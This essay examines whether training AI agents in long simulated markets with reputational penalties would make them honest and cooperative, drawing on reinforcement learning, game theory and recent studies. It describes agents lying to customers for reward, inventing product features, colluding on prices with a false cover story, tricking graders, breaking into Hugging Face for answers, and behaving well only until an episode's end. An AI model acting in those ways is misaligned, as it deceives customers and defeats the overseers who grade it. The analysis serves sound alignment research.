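# Training AI agents under long-term reputational consequences: would it make them cooperative and honest?

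## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as writing to customers, setting prices or running code. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely. The reward normally depends on the result of one task. Some people who worry about dishonest agents have suggested training them in long simulated dealings with the same customers and partners, where an agent that cheats early loses trade later and so ends with less reward. The model for this is ordinary business, where a shopkeeper who doesn't value honesty may still give correct change because he wants his customers to come back.

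### A refund at the end of the week

Suppose an agent runs a small online shop in a simulation, and its reward is the shop's bank balance after seven days. On the seventh day, a customer returns a broken kettle and asks for the $30 refund she is owed under the shop's terms. The agent falsely replies that the warranty excludes this kind of fault and keeps the money. The simulation ends before the customer can write a review, warn a friend or take her next order elsewhere, so the balance is $30 higher than if the agent had paid. This example is invented, but language models running simulated businesses have refused refunds of this kind.

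In training, as the research institute Epoch AI describes it, a model attempts a task using a set of permitted actions, a grader (typically automated) scores the attempts, and the scores are used to update the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The environment consists of the permitted actions and the surroundings that determine their effects, here the shop, its customers and its bank account. An episode is one complete run of the task. If the trainers run the week many times, and the attempts that contain the false warranty claim end with $30 more than the honest ones, the update makes such claims more likely. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward in a way the designers did not intend, here by lying to customers to increase the shop's profit.

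The problem is the horizon, which is how far ahead consequences count toward reward. Suppose the customer would have brought the shop $4 of profit a month if she had got her refund. If the episode runs for twelve more months, the refusal gains $30 and loses $48, so the honest attempts now score higher. But trainers often also apply a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to the same reward now. With a discount factor of 0.9 per month, the lost year of trade counts as only about $26, and refusing scores higher again. At that discount factor, extending the episode by a year is not enough to make honesty score higher, even when the customer is certain to find out and leave.

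Fiora's post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* (2026) applies this diagnosis to real systems. Fiora wrote it after agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers. Fiora argues that reinforcement learning, as laboratories practise it, can "teach models to pursue reward on the time-scale of single training examples". OpenAI was bound to catch the agents, so on this reading a model with almost any longer-term aim would have held back. After a prediction in the post about a rival company's models failed, Fiora added a note telling readers to discount most of the post.

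It is also unclear how closely a model's planning horizon matches the one it was trained on. In an exchange under *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant expects sneaky behaviour only where it increases reward within the period that counts, which is currently short. Another replies that a ten-year-old can pursue a thirty-year career plan without having lived through one. That reply is about a hypothetical future kind of AI that learns more like brains do, not about how language models are trained today.

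### The proposal, step by step

Put together from its scattered statements, the training proposal runs roughly like this:

1. The agent gets a long-running job, such as a shop to manage for a simulated year.
2. The same customers, suppliers and competitors stay for the whole episode and remember how the agent treated them.
3. A record of its conduct builds up in reviews, complaints and gossip, and newcomers can consult it.
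4. Partners act on what they know. They buy less, demand payment in advance or go elsewhere, and the agent's income falls.
5. When the year is over, the trainers update the model from the total result.

Much of this scheme's appeal is that nobody has to label lies. A grader who cannot tell whether the warranty covered the kettle can still read the shop's bank balance. The drawback is the problem of credit assignment. The training update has to connect poor results in September with something the agent wrote in March, although many other things could have caused them.

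### Reputation in the environment, in the reward, or on the platform

Three different projects go by similar descriptions, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The steps above put reputation *in the environment*. The reward is still money, or whatever the task is about, and a bad name matters only because simulated people respond to it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested part of this idea with language models. They trained shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers, using models that were small for their time and are now old. When customers rated the conversation as soon as it ended, satisfaction rose during training while the value they got from their purchases fell below zero. One assistant told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when neither did. The researchers then let customers see how the purchase turned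 out before rating it. The assistant trained on those ratings truthfully said that no product met the requirement. This is good evidence that the timing of the reward can affect whether a model learns to lie. It is not yet evidence about reputation, because customers did not learn about earlier customers' experiences.

*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the full idea, though with much smaller learning agents and no language model. Its agents learn how to judge one another, and how to act on those judgements, entirely from the rewards their environment gives them. According to the paper, the main obstacle is delayed and noisy feedback, because each agent's policy and reputation keep changing together.

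A designer can avoid much of the waiting by adding a score for the agent's standing to its reward. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) combines the environment's reward with an intrinsic reward that mainly reflects an aversion to having a lower reputation than one's peers. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reshapes the agents' rewards to encourage cooperation and discourage free-riding. In the kettle case, such an agent could lose reward on the day of the refusal, without a simulated year, but only if the formula for standing counted the refusal as misconduct. The formula is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, and the agent learns to satisfy the formula. Song and colleagues object to building reputation in this way because they think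 it leaves agents less able to generalise and adapt.

Reputation *on the platform* involves no training. A marketplace attaches ratings, deposits or exclusions to agents that other people built, which changes what pays without changing the model. The most complete specification of a reputational penalty for language models belongs here. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulate a marketplace whose operator sees customer complaints and never learns whether a product description is true. A seller's reputation *r* runs from 0 to 1. Each round it recovers a little towards 1 and then drops by a penalty

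*P* = *c* (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *D* is the complaint rate and *c* sets the overall severity. The threshold *τ* forgives the complaints that even an honest seller gets from mistaken buyers. The factor with *λ* makes the penalty steeper for well-regarded sellers, because buyers scrutinise them less and so report fewer of their lies. With the authors' value of about 3.6 for *λ*, a seller at the top of the scale loses 4.6 times as much reputation for the same excess complaints as one at the bottom. Lower reputation then means fewer sales.

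The penalty protected buyers partly by reducing liars' sales, but on its own it hardly changed what the sellers wrote. The four language models that Yang and colleagues tested, none of them recent, kept inventing product features while their ratings fell. They invented far fewer once the researchers' software added a short note to the model's context after each fall, reminding it to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider its recent changes. With the note kept in context from then on, the share of invented claims among those the sellers added fell by around 0.6 for two of the models, and by 0.17 and 0.34 for the others. A rational seller would not have needed the note, but these models apparently did not connect the lost sales with their own inventions. The training proposal relies on the weight update to make that connection.

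Reputation on the platform has also had mixed results in other simulations. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o for both buyers and sellers, with ratings that could appear only after a delay. Sellers misrepresented quality when ratings were the only check on them. They did so less when the market added warrants, which are deposits that a seller forfeits if a buyer successfully challenges the description. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* compares several mechanisms on the same models and games. Contracts and mediation did best, and reputation did less well. Neither result shows how a model trained under such ratings would behave.

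### Who has suggested what

The phrase "economic alignment" belongs to the platform approach and comes from RNWY's *OpenAI's Confessions & The Case for Economic Alignment* (2026), a blog post by a company that builds identity and reputation infrastructure for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in the idea. The post responds to an OpenAI method that rewards a model for confessing its own misbehaviour. RNWY argues that such training tries to make deception impossible, which gets harder as models get better at recognising when they are in training. Human societies, it says, only try to make deception a bad strategy. For this to work with AI agents, RNWY says the agents must care about future access or resources, the network must be valuable enough that exclusion is a serious loss, cheating must have a real chance of being detected, and there must be many independent participants, so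 that several of them can see it.

RNWY calls the task "not a training problem". Its first condition seems less secure than its post suggests, because the sellers in Yang and colleagues' market responded so little to the penalty alone. RNWY also overstates the case for repeated games by calling cooperation the "dominant strategy" in them. A dominant strategy is best whatever the other side does, and cooperation is not the best response to someone who always cheats. Still, RNWY's concern about models that recognise training is somewhat relevant to simulated customers.

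Yang and colleagues' equations seem to have no published counterpart for training language models under reputation. Such a counterpart would specify an environment, a rule for how simulated customers pass on what they know, and a reward function. The idea is scattered across informal sources, mostly online posts and their comments.

Perhaps the most direct call for this kind of training is half a sentence in Fiora's post, which says that better training would cultivate virtues in models, for instance through "social interactions in multi-agent environments designed to foster cooperation". The post does not describe such an environment. Fiora mainly argues that a model should already have good values when the hard training on tasks begins. One critic replied that the post overrates how well a model's starting values survive that training. The same doubt would apply to good habits learned in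 a simulated market if a long course of ordinary single-task training followed.

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (2026) develops a related idea by considering how training can discourage a model from admitting failure. A model that has run out of legitimate ways to fix a piece of code could tell the user that it is stuck. But the essay supposes that many training environments contain no user, only a grader that checks the code, so the admission is never rewarded. The model can get reward only by carrying on, including by tricking the grader, and after enough of this it learns never to stop. The obvious fix is to add deliberately impossible tasks, such as a bug in a repository that does not exist, and reward the model for saying that they are impossible. If all of these tasks are short, however, the model may learn that it should admit defeat early on but not after hours of work.

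The essay's author also argues that because many contractors and companies build environments, their simulated users probably disagree about when an agent should ask, refuse, push back or confess. A model can't learn a general rule from users who contradict one another, but it can learn to recognise whose environment it is in, or to ignore the user and press on. The author admits there is no direct evidence that simulated users are this careless or inconsistent. If they are, simulated customers with memories would have the same problem. If customers forgive an admitted mistake in one environment and punish it in another, the agent will learn to tell the two environments apart.

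The suggestion that training among other agents might select for honesty is older. In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, Richard Ngo (2021) set out claims about training many agents together as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), without endorsing them all. One was that this is among the most dangerous routes, because competition with other humans plausibly gave our species its talents for deception and manipulation. A commenter replied that honesty arose the same way. Another objected that honesty evolved in groups that could penalize lying, and that an AI dealing with humans is under no such pressure. This second commenter thought deception would almost certainly win in that setting, and quite likely among AIs too. The first commenter thought multi-agent training might supply the missing pressure, but added that the resulting AIs might be honest only with other AIs.

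Ngo's earlier post, *Multi-agent safety* (2020), gave a reason to take that possibility seriously. Agents trained in rich simulated societies learn much of their behaviour from interacting with one another and comparatively little from the reward function. A designer who rewards profit may therefore also get coalitions, and cannot easily choose whose interests those coalitions serve.

### Honesty, cooperation and collusion

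People who make these suggestions switch freely between "cooperative" and "honest", but an agent can be one without being the other. Here, an agent is honest if it doesn't cause others to believe what it thinks is false, whether or not they could find out. Cooperation applies to social dilemmas, where each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. An agent cooperates when it makes the choice that is better for the group but worse for itself.

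For example, two agents might run rival shops that sell the same water filter, which costs each of them $6. Competition would push the price to $8, and at equal prices each shop sells 100 a week. The agents agree to charge $12, so each makes $600 a week instead of the $200 it would make under competition. Either could make $1,000 in a week by cutting its price to $11 and taking all 200 sales, but both keep to the agreement. The two sellers are fully cooperating with each other, since each keeps its promise when it could gain by breaking it. But their customers pay $4 too much, and when customers ask about the new price, both agents falsely say that the supplier has become more expensive.

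This is collusion, cooperation among some parties at the expense of others, and long dealings with the same partners can strengthen it. Each agent has a spotless reputation with its rival, the only party able to punish a price cut. Customers can leave only if there is another seller. A training update based on the year's total profit would reinforce the whole arrangement, including the story about the supplier. The problem also extends beyond prices. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson counts the break-in at Hugging Face as a case of agents secretly coordinating against an outside company.

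Sellers can collude without lying. Two sellers who match each other's high prices without saying why are still colluding, though perhaps not deceiving anyone. A seller can also be honest without being cooperative. A shop that announces before the sale that it never gives refunds may be ungenerous, but it misleads nobody. The agent in the first example differs from that shop because it lied about the warranty. If its customer believes the lie, she has nothing to complain about in a review and may buy from the agent again.

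## What repeated-game theory predicts about reputation

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists and biologists have used it to find when the prospect of future dealings keeps selfish parties honest. Many of their answers are inequalities that the designer of a simulated market could check. These answers mostly describe players who care only about their own payoff and calculate perfectly, and experiments are needed to find out whether learning agents ever come to behave this way.

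### Retaliation with no end date

In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two selfish players who meet once both defect and get 1 each.

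Now let them play over and over with a discount factor of *d* per round, and suppose each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. Steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). Defecting today brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The two strategies then form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy if the other does not. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold. When *d* is below 0.5, the players in that game defect in every round of every equilibrium.

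Strategies milder than permanent retaliation sustain cooperation only if players are more patient. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A player facing it can defect once for 5 points, then cooperate through one round of retaliation for 0, after which both cooperate again. Cooperating throughout would have earned 3 points in each of those two rounds. Defecting brings no gain if 3 + 3*d* ≥ 5, so here *d* must be at least two thirds.

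The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit for tat famous with two computer tournaments, which he described in a 1984 book. Game theorists submitted strategies, and in the first tournament each strategy played each of the others for 200 rounds. Tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won both tournaments. It can never outscore the player it is facing, but it won on total points because it got many partners to cooperate, while the trickier entries got into conflicts over small gains. Its success depended on the other entries. A lone tit-for-tat player among constant defectors does badly, although a small cluster of them can do well if they meet one another often enough. If players sometimes make mistakes, two tit-for-tat players can keep retaliating against each other for many rounds.

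### A known last round

Suppose instead that both players know the game has exactly ten rounds. Nothing follows the tenth, so both defect in it. Both know that nothing they do in the ninth will change this, so they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and would apply in a game of a thousand rounds. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, prove a similar result for a population of strangers who take turns at helping and being helped. If everyone knows when the game ends, universal defection is the only equilibrium in which every threat is credible, even if everyone can see all of everyone's past actions.

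This is less damaging to the training proposal than it sounds, because simulated customers need not be rational players, and the designers can program them to leave after being cheated. The agent then has a reason to behave well until too little time remains for the lost business to outweigh the gain from cheating. In the kettle example, where refusing a refund gained $30 and cost $4 a month, paying the refund is more profitable, without discounting, as long as at least eight months remain. An agent that knows the simulated year ends on 31 December would pay refunds in March and refuse them in September.

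The obvious remedy is to hide the end date. If a game continues after each round with probability *d*, it lasts 1/(1 − *d*) rounds on average, and its expected payoffs are the same as in an endless game with a discount factor of *d*. Players can't reason back from the last round because they don't know which round will be the last. Much less uncertainty may be enough, since *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. (A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) Fudenberg and Maskin note that a game with several one-round equilibria can support cooperation even with a fixed end, because players can reward or punish earlier conduct by choosing among those equilibria in the final rounds.

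### Doubt about who the other player is

When people play the prisoner's dilemma for a fixed number of rounds in experiments, they often cooperate for some time, although standard theory predicts that they will defect in every round. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) explains this cooperation by a small doubt about what kind of player the opponent is. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that the seller can only play tit for tat, but the seller is actually selfish and rational. If the seller makes a move that tit for tat would not make, the buyer learns the truth, and both defect for the rest of the game. The seller therefore imitates tit for tat to keep the buyer uncertain, and the buyer does well by cooperating for as long as the imitation lasts.

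Kreps and colleagues prove a minimum for how long cooperation must last. With the payoffs used above and a doubt of 1%, their formula implies that the selfish seller is certain to play tit for tat while more than 602 rounds remain. With a doubt of 10%, the threshold is 62 rounds. These thresholds don't depend on the total length of the game, so in a game of 10,000 rounds the selfish seller plays tit for tat nearly all the way through. Kreps and colleagues expect cooperation to last longer than these bounds guarantee. Andreoni and Miller tested the model on people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted their behaviour well.

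Whether doubt leads to cooperation, though, depends on what the players suspect. Kreps and colleagues also consider players who suspect that the other enjoys cooperating with a cooperator. If only one side has this suspicion, both defect throughout. If both have it, they may cooperate, but constant defection can still be an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin show that even a slight suspicion can support practically any outcome that an endless game allows, depending on which odd type of player is suspected.

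A selfish player in these models behaves well because it gains when others mistake it for a cooperative player, and it stops when too few rounds remain to make the pretense worthwhile. Good conduct over a long simulated run is therefore weak evidence about what an agent would do near the end of such a run.

### Cheating that customers may not notice

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that each player sees what the other did. A customer who believes a false warranty claim does not. Suppose that an agent gains *g* = $5 by refusing a refund, and that customers notice the cheating with probability *q* = 0.5. If they do, the agent loses *L* = $1 of trade in every later period. Today's value of that loss is *L*(*d* + *d*² + …), or *Ld*/(1 − *d*), and the agent suffers it with probability *q*. Honesty therefore pays when

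*qLd*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *g*, which means *d* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *qL*).

With these numbers, the discount factor must be at least 5/5.5, or about 0.91. The table gives the threshold for other chances of being noticed. It also gives the average length of a market whose random ending has the same effect as each threshold discount factor.

| Chance that customers notice | Lowest discount factor at which honesty pays | Average length in periods |
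|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.980 | 51 |
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 501 |

When detection is already unlikely, making it ten times less likely means the market must last about ten times as long to keep the agent honest. The kettle refund shows the same trade-off. At a discount factor of 0.9 per month, losing $4 a month forever costs $36 in today's terms, so the $30 refund is worth paying if the customer is sure to find out. It was not worth paying in the earlier example because the simulation stopped after a year. If the customer has only a 50% chance of finding out, the expected loss falls to $18 and refusing is more profitable again. An agent can also lower its chance of detection by learning to lie more convincingly. It then moves down the table, and the horizon that used to keep it honest becomes too short.

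This calculation assumes that customers either notice the cheating or don't. Real evidence is usually more ambiguous, because honest sellers get bad reviews too. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) examines how this ambiguity affects a reputation over time. Its model can be read as a seller who stays in business indefinitely and a series of customers who each buy once. Customers see public signals, such as reviews, which are more often good when the seller took care. They think she may be a committed type who always takes care, but she is an ordinary seller who would rather cut corners.

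At first, the seller benefits from customers' uncertainty about whether she is committed to careful work. Suppose careful work gets a good review 90% of the time and careless work 50%. In the paper's example, a seller who always took care and had her customers' trust would earn 2 per sale. If customers know that she is ordinary, she can average at most 1.75 in equilibrium, however patient she is, because even careful work sometimes gets a bad review. If they think she may be committed, a patient seller can expect to average close to 2, measured from the start of the game.

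But this reputation cannot last. Say customers are 99% sure that she is committed, and believe that an ordinary seller would be careless half the time. One bad review lowers their confidence only to about 97%, whereas if they had been 50% sure, it would have fallen to 25%. A seller with an excellent reputation can thus be careless now and then with almost no damage to it. But if she really is careless half the time, customers who began 99% sure will be down to about even odds after some thirty sales. An ordinary seller also cannot settle into taking care every time. If customers expected ordinary sellers to do that, they would learn nothing about her type from reviews and would ignore them, so she would have no reason to take care. Cripps and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of their model, customers almost surely learn her type in the end. If customers saw her conduct directly,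 a reputation could last for ever, because a single lapse would reveal that she was not committed.

The penalty in Yang and colleagues' marketplace may work against this because it is steeper for well-regarded sellers, although the researchers chose it for a different reason. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need something that keeps renewing customers' uncertainty. A simulated market could do this by having shops change owners from time to time. Letting sellers drop a bad record by easily taking a new name would be different, because it would remove the penalty.

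### Reputation among strangers

In a large market, an agent may never meet the same customer twice, so tit for tat does not help. Cooperation then has to depend on indirect reciprocity, in which others treat an agent according to how it treated third parties. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models this with randomly drawn pairs. One player, the donor, can give up an amount *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*. A donor's image score rises by one when it helps and falls by one when it refuses, and players differ in how high the other player's score must be before they help. Players with higher payoffs leave more offspring.

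In one simulation of 100 players, helping gave the recipient a payoff of 1 and reduced the helper's payoff by 0.1. Players had only 2.5 interactions per lifetime on average. After 166 generations, every player's rule was to help anyone whose score was not negative.

A simpler version of the model gives an exact condition. Suppose the other players help anyone they believe to be good, and give strangers the benefit of the doubt. Refusing to help saves *c*. It costs the refuser *b* later, but only if the next potential donor has heard about it, which happens with probability *q*. Helping can therefore pay only if *qb* > *c*, or

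*q* > *c*/*b*.

Players must also expect to play more than (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*) rounds on average. With a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.1, that is about 1.2 rounds when players know everyone's record, 3 when they know 20% of the records, and 21 when they know 11%. Even when both conditions hold, defectors win if too few players discriminate at the start.

For reputation to sustain cooperation, more people also have to learn about each interaction as the market grows. When about ten random onlookers saw each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

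Zhu and colleagues derive a similar condition for patience. In their game, players alternate between giving and receiving, so help costs *c* now and can bring *b* one round later. Cooperation is possible if the discount factor is at least *c*/*b*, provided everyone sees what donors do or recipients report it truthfully to everyone. If only the two parties know what happened, universal defection is the only credible equilibrium. Universal defection remains an equilibrium even with gossip, because no one gains by acting on reports that everyone else ignores.

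Image scoring has a flaw that matters for anyone designing a rating system. It counts every refusal against the refuser, whatever the reason. If a supplier won't ship to a customer who is known not to pay, its score falls just as a cheat's would. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, give a general condition that shows why this undermines cooperation. Helping is worthwhile when

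(chance of a good name after helping − chance after refusing) × value of a good name > *c*.

Under image scoring, the difference in brackets is the same whether the recipient is honest or a cheat. So if a player benefits from helping honest people, they benefit equally from helping cheats, and nobody has a selfish reason to punish cheats. Nowak and Sigmund pointed out that players who refuse to help low scorers lower their own score. In their long simulations, cooperation repeatedly collapsed and recovered. Unconditional helpers spread by chance among the discriminating players, defectors then spread by exploiting them, and discriminating players eventually drove out the defectors. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, found that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once players make errors.

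Under their alternative, called standing, a donor loses its good standing if it refuses to help someone in good standing, but not if it refuses someone in bad standing. Cooperation is then stable even with errors, but observers need to know the recipient's record as well as what the donor did. Glynatsi and colleagues show that under a rule of this kind, a good reputation can be worth exactly one extra benefit *b*. If observers record the wrong verdict 10% of the time, the difference in brackets shrinks from 1 to 0.8, so helping someone in good standing is worthwhile only when the benefit is more than 1.25 times the cost.

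Standing is one of eight rules that Ohtsuki and Iwasa found in a systematic search for rules that keep cooperation stable. Under all eight, a player with a good reputation keeps it after refusing to help someone with a bad one, and a player with a bad reputation can repair it by helping someone with a good one. Their search assumed that everyone agrees about everyone's reputation. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. When observers form their own opinions from incomplete and noisy observations, disagreements can spread until the population splits into camps that consider each other bad, even though everyone follows the same rule. Replacing the labels "good" and "bad" with graded scores helped, because a single misread action no longer turned a good reputation into a bad one.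 Four of the eight rules then kept cooperation well above 75% even when observers misread 10% of actions.

A rating based only on complaints, like the one in Yang and colleagues' marketplace, has the same weakness as image scoring. If a seller refuses a fraudulent refund claim and the claimant complains, the seller's rating falls just as if it had cheated an honest customer. An agent trained on such ratings may learn to grant fraudulent refunds.

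### What else a long horizon supports

Under the conditions so far, good conduct can be an equilibrium, but the folk theorem shows that it usually isn't the only one. In Fudenberg and Maskin's version for two players, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if both players are patient enough and each gets more than the other could hold it down to. In the proof, if either player departs from the agreed course, each holds the other's payoff down as far as it can for a fixed number of rounds, long enough to wipe out the gain from departing, and then both return to the agreed course. A player who fails to carry out the punishment restarts it, so both carry it out. With more than two players, the theorem needs a further technical condition.

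In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player can always secure 1 by defecting. Any feasible pair of average payoffs above 1 can therefore be sustained in equilibrium if the players are patient enough. For example, one player might cooperate in every round while the other defects in every second round, so that the first averages 1.5 and the second 4. If any deviation would lead both to defect forever, neither gains by deviating at a discount factor of 0.9. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, at any discount factor. A long horizon therefore makes fair cooperation possible, but players may still end up in exploitation or mutual defection.

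It also permits cartels. In units of $200, the two water-filter sellers in the earlier example each make 3 a week at the agreed price and 1 under competition, while a seller who undercuts makes 5 and leaves the other with 0. These are the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs used here. The cartel holds at any weekly discount factor of at least 0.5, because each seller sees the other's price cut at once. The $5 refund, by contrast, was worth paying only at a discount factor of at least 0.83 per period even when customers were certain to notice the cheating, and 0.91 when they had an even chance. These numbers are invented, but cartels are likely to be easier to sustain than honesty in many markets, since rivals can usually see a price and customers often can't detect a lie. At a discount factor of 0.8 per period, the sellers would keep their cartel and still refuse the refund. Raising it to 0.95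 would make the refund worth paying, but would also make the cartel more stable.

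## How delayed reputational harm could be turned into a training reward

The inequalities of repeated-game theory apply to players who already know what they will lose by cheating. A model in training has to learn this from its reward, so the credit assignment problem arises again.

### Discounting and noise

Suppose the shop agent takes about 500 steps a month, where a step is one message or one action, such as changing a price. If a lie in March drives customers away in September, the shop loses money about 3,000 steps after the lie. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, that loss keeps 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, of its weight. A lie that gains $30 immediately would therefore increase the agent's total discounted reward unless it later lost the shop more than about $600. The table shows how much weight a penalty keeps at other delays and discount factors.

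| Discount factor per step | 30 steps later | 300 steps later | 3,000 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 74% | 5% | almost none |
| 0.999 | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.9999 | 99.7% | 97% | 74% |

A discount factor of 0.999 per step compounds to about 0.61 over a month of 500 steps, well below the 0.9 per month in the kettle example.

Trainers can set the discount factor to 1, so that every dollar in the final balance counts equally. That leaves the noise. Suppose that one lie lowers the final balance by *δ* = $100 on average, after counting what it gained, and that luck makes balances vary between runs with a standard deviation of *σ* = $2,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a researcher comparing honest runs with lying ones needs about

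*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ*/*δ*)² ≈ 6,300

runs of each kind. These figures are illustrative, but the formula shows what matters. If the lie cost $1,000 instead of $100, 63 runs of each kind would be enough.

Training does not require a statistically significant difference in any single batch of runs, because many small updates can add up. But if an update compared 16 honest runs with 16 that contained the lie, the lying runs would have the higher average reward about 44% of the time, and the update would then make lying more likely. Either way, it would also reinforce or discourage everything else the agent wrote in those runs.

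A habit of lying is much easier to detect. If the agent told 50 such lies a year and the losses simply added up, its balance would be $5,000 lower, and the difference would be detectable in a handful of runs. Training on the final balance is therefore better suited to discouraging habitual lying than the occasional well-chosen lie.

Long runs are also slow and expensive. If each step takes 10 seconds, a simulated year of 6,000 steps takes about 17 hours. Trainers can run many simulated years in parallel, but they still have to wait most of a day for results before each update. At an assumed $30 of computing per run, the 12,600 runs in the comparison would cost about $380,000.

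### How long training episodes are now

Developers publish little about the length of their training episodes. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, discussed it in an interview recorded in December 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast. According to the transcript, he said that "maybe" developers will train "over a week or a month at most". He was giving a personal expectation about future training, so the remark is poor evidence of what any company does now. People have quoted him as saying that reinforcement learning currently runs over "a week at most", but that wording is a paraphrase from the show notes by the host, Robert Wiblin.

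Shah mentioned it while explaining why he doesn't expect accidental training in deception to produce an AI that wants to take over the world. He argues that a model that learns to deceive on week-long tasks will, by default, seek a high score at the end of the week, whereas a takeover would require much longer-term aims. He accepts that short-term deception might generalise to such aims. Year-long episodes would weaken his argument, even if a simulated year took only 17 hours to run, because they would reward planning over that whole year, including any deceptive planning that succeeded.

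### Bringing the loss closer to the lie

One remedy is to have the simulator skip quiet weeks, so that a cheated customer's next decision comes 30 steps after the lie instead of 3,000. At a discount factor of 0.999, any loss from that decision then keeps 97% of its weight. The runs also take less compute. This approach assumes that the skipped events don't matter. An agent that has only seen complaints arrive quickly may also draw the wrong conclusion in a real market where they take months.

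The hindsight method of Liang and colleagues is an extreme form of compression. Simulated customers see how a purchase turned out before they rate the assistant. A language model simulates the outcomes, and Liang and colleagues argue that errors in its predictions don't give the assistant a reason to lie, as long as the model has no access to the sales conversation. Nothing the assistant says can then make the predicted outcome look better. Assistants trained this way only on shopping also did better on general tests of truthfulness, which suggests that the effect can carry over to other tasks.

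A second approach trains another model to estimate, at every step, how much reward is still to come. An action's training signal is its immediate reward plus the change in that estimate. Suppose the estimate is $20,000 before the refund request and $19,870 after the refusal, and the refusal itself brings in $30. With no discounting, the refusal scores $30 + $19,870 − $20,000 = −$100 on the same day. The estimator can pool evidence from many customers and many kinds of lie, so it does not need 6,300 runs for each. But it has to learn from the same noisy balances, and if it cannot tell a false warranty claim from a true one, it will give both the same value.

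Trainers can also wait until the run is over and then assign parts of the total reward to the steps that caused them. If a customer stops ordering in September and her simulated memory contains the refusal in March, software can attribute her lost orders to that message. The total reward stays the same, but other customers' orders no longer obscure the effect of the refusal. This assumes that the memory contains the true cause, but a language model playing a customer may generate a reason that had little to do with its decision.

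A more reliable check is to save the simulation just before the refund request and run it forward twice with the same random events, once with the refusal and once with the refund. If the paired final balances had a correlation of 0.99, the example that needs 6,300 runs of each kind would need only 63 pairs. But the correlation would probably fall over a long run, because a small difference in one message changes the replies and everything that follows.

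The remaining remedy avoids the wait by having a judge, either a person or another model, read the message immediately and forecast its effect on the shop's reputation. Neither discounting nor a lucky month can then hide the penalty, but the training depends on an accurate forecast. A judge that predicts only reputational harm will approve a lie that no customer is likely to discover.

### What the simulator has to specify

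Except where a judge supplies the whole penalty, these remedies depend on the simulated market's rules, which determine what conduct is rewarded. The designers must first decide what each agent can observe. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes markets in which four expert sellers compete for four customers, all of them language models, for up to 16 rounds. Each agent sees only its own history, and there is no public record, so a seller that cheats one customer loses at most that customer's trade. In a comparison condition, the sellers' labels change at random between rounds, so customers cannot recognise them. A training project would need a similar comparison to find out whether reputation changed the agent's conduct or the model would have behaved that way anyway.

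Training also depends on how soon buyers learn that the agent cheated. If the first review appears after 40 sales, the agent can cheat 40 customers before it loses any trade. Earlier reviews make it easier for the agent to learn that cheating loses trade, but they also train it for a market in which buyers discover lies sooner than they do in reality.

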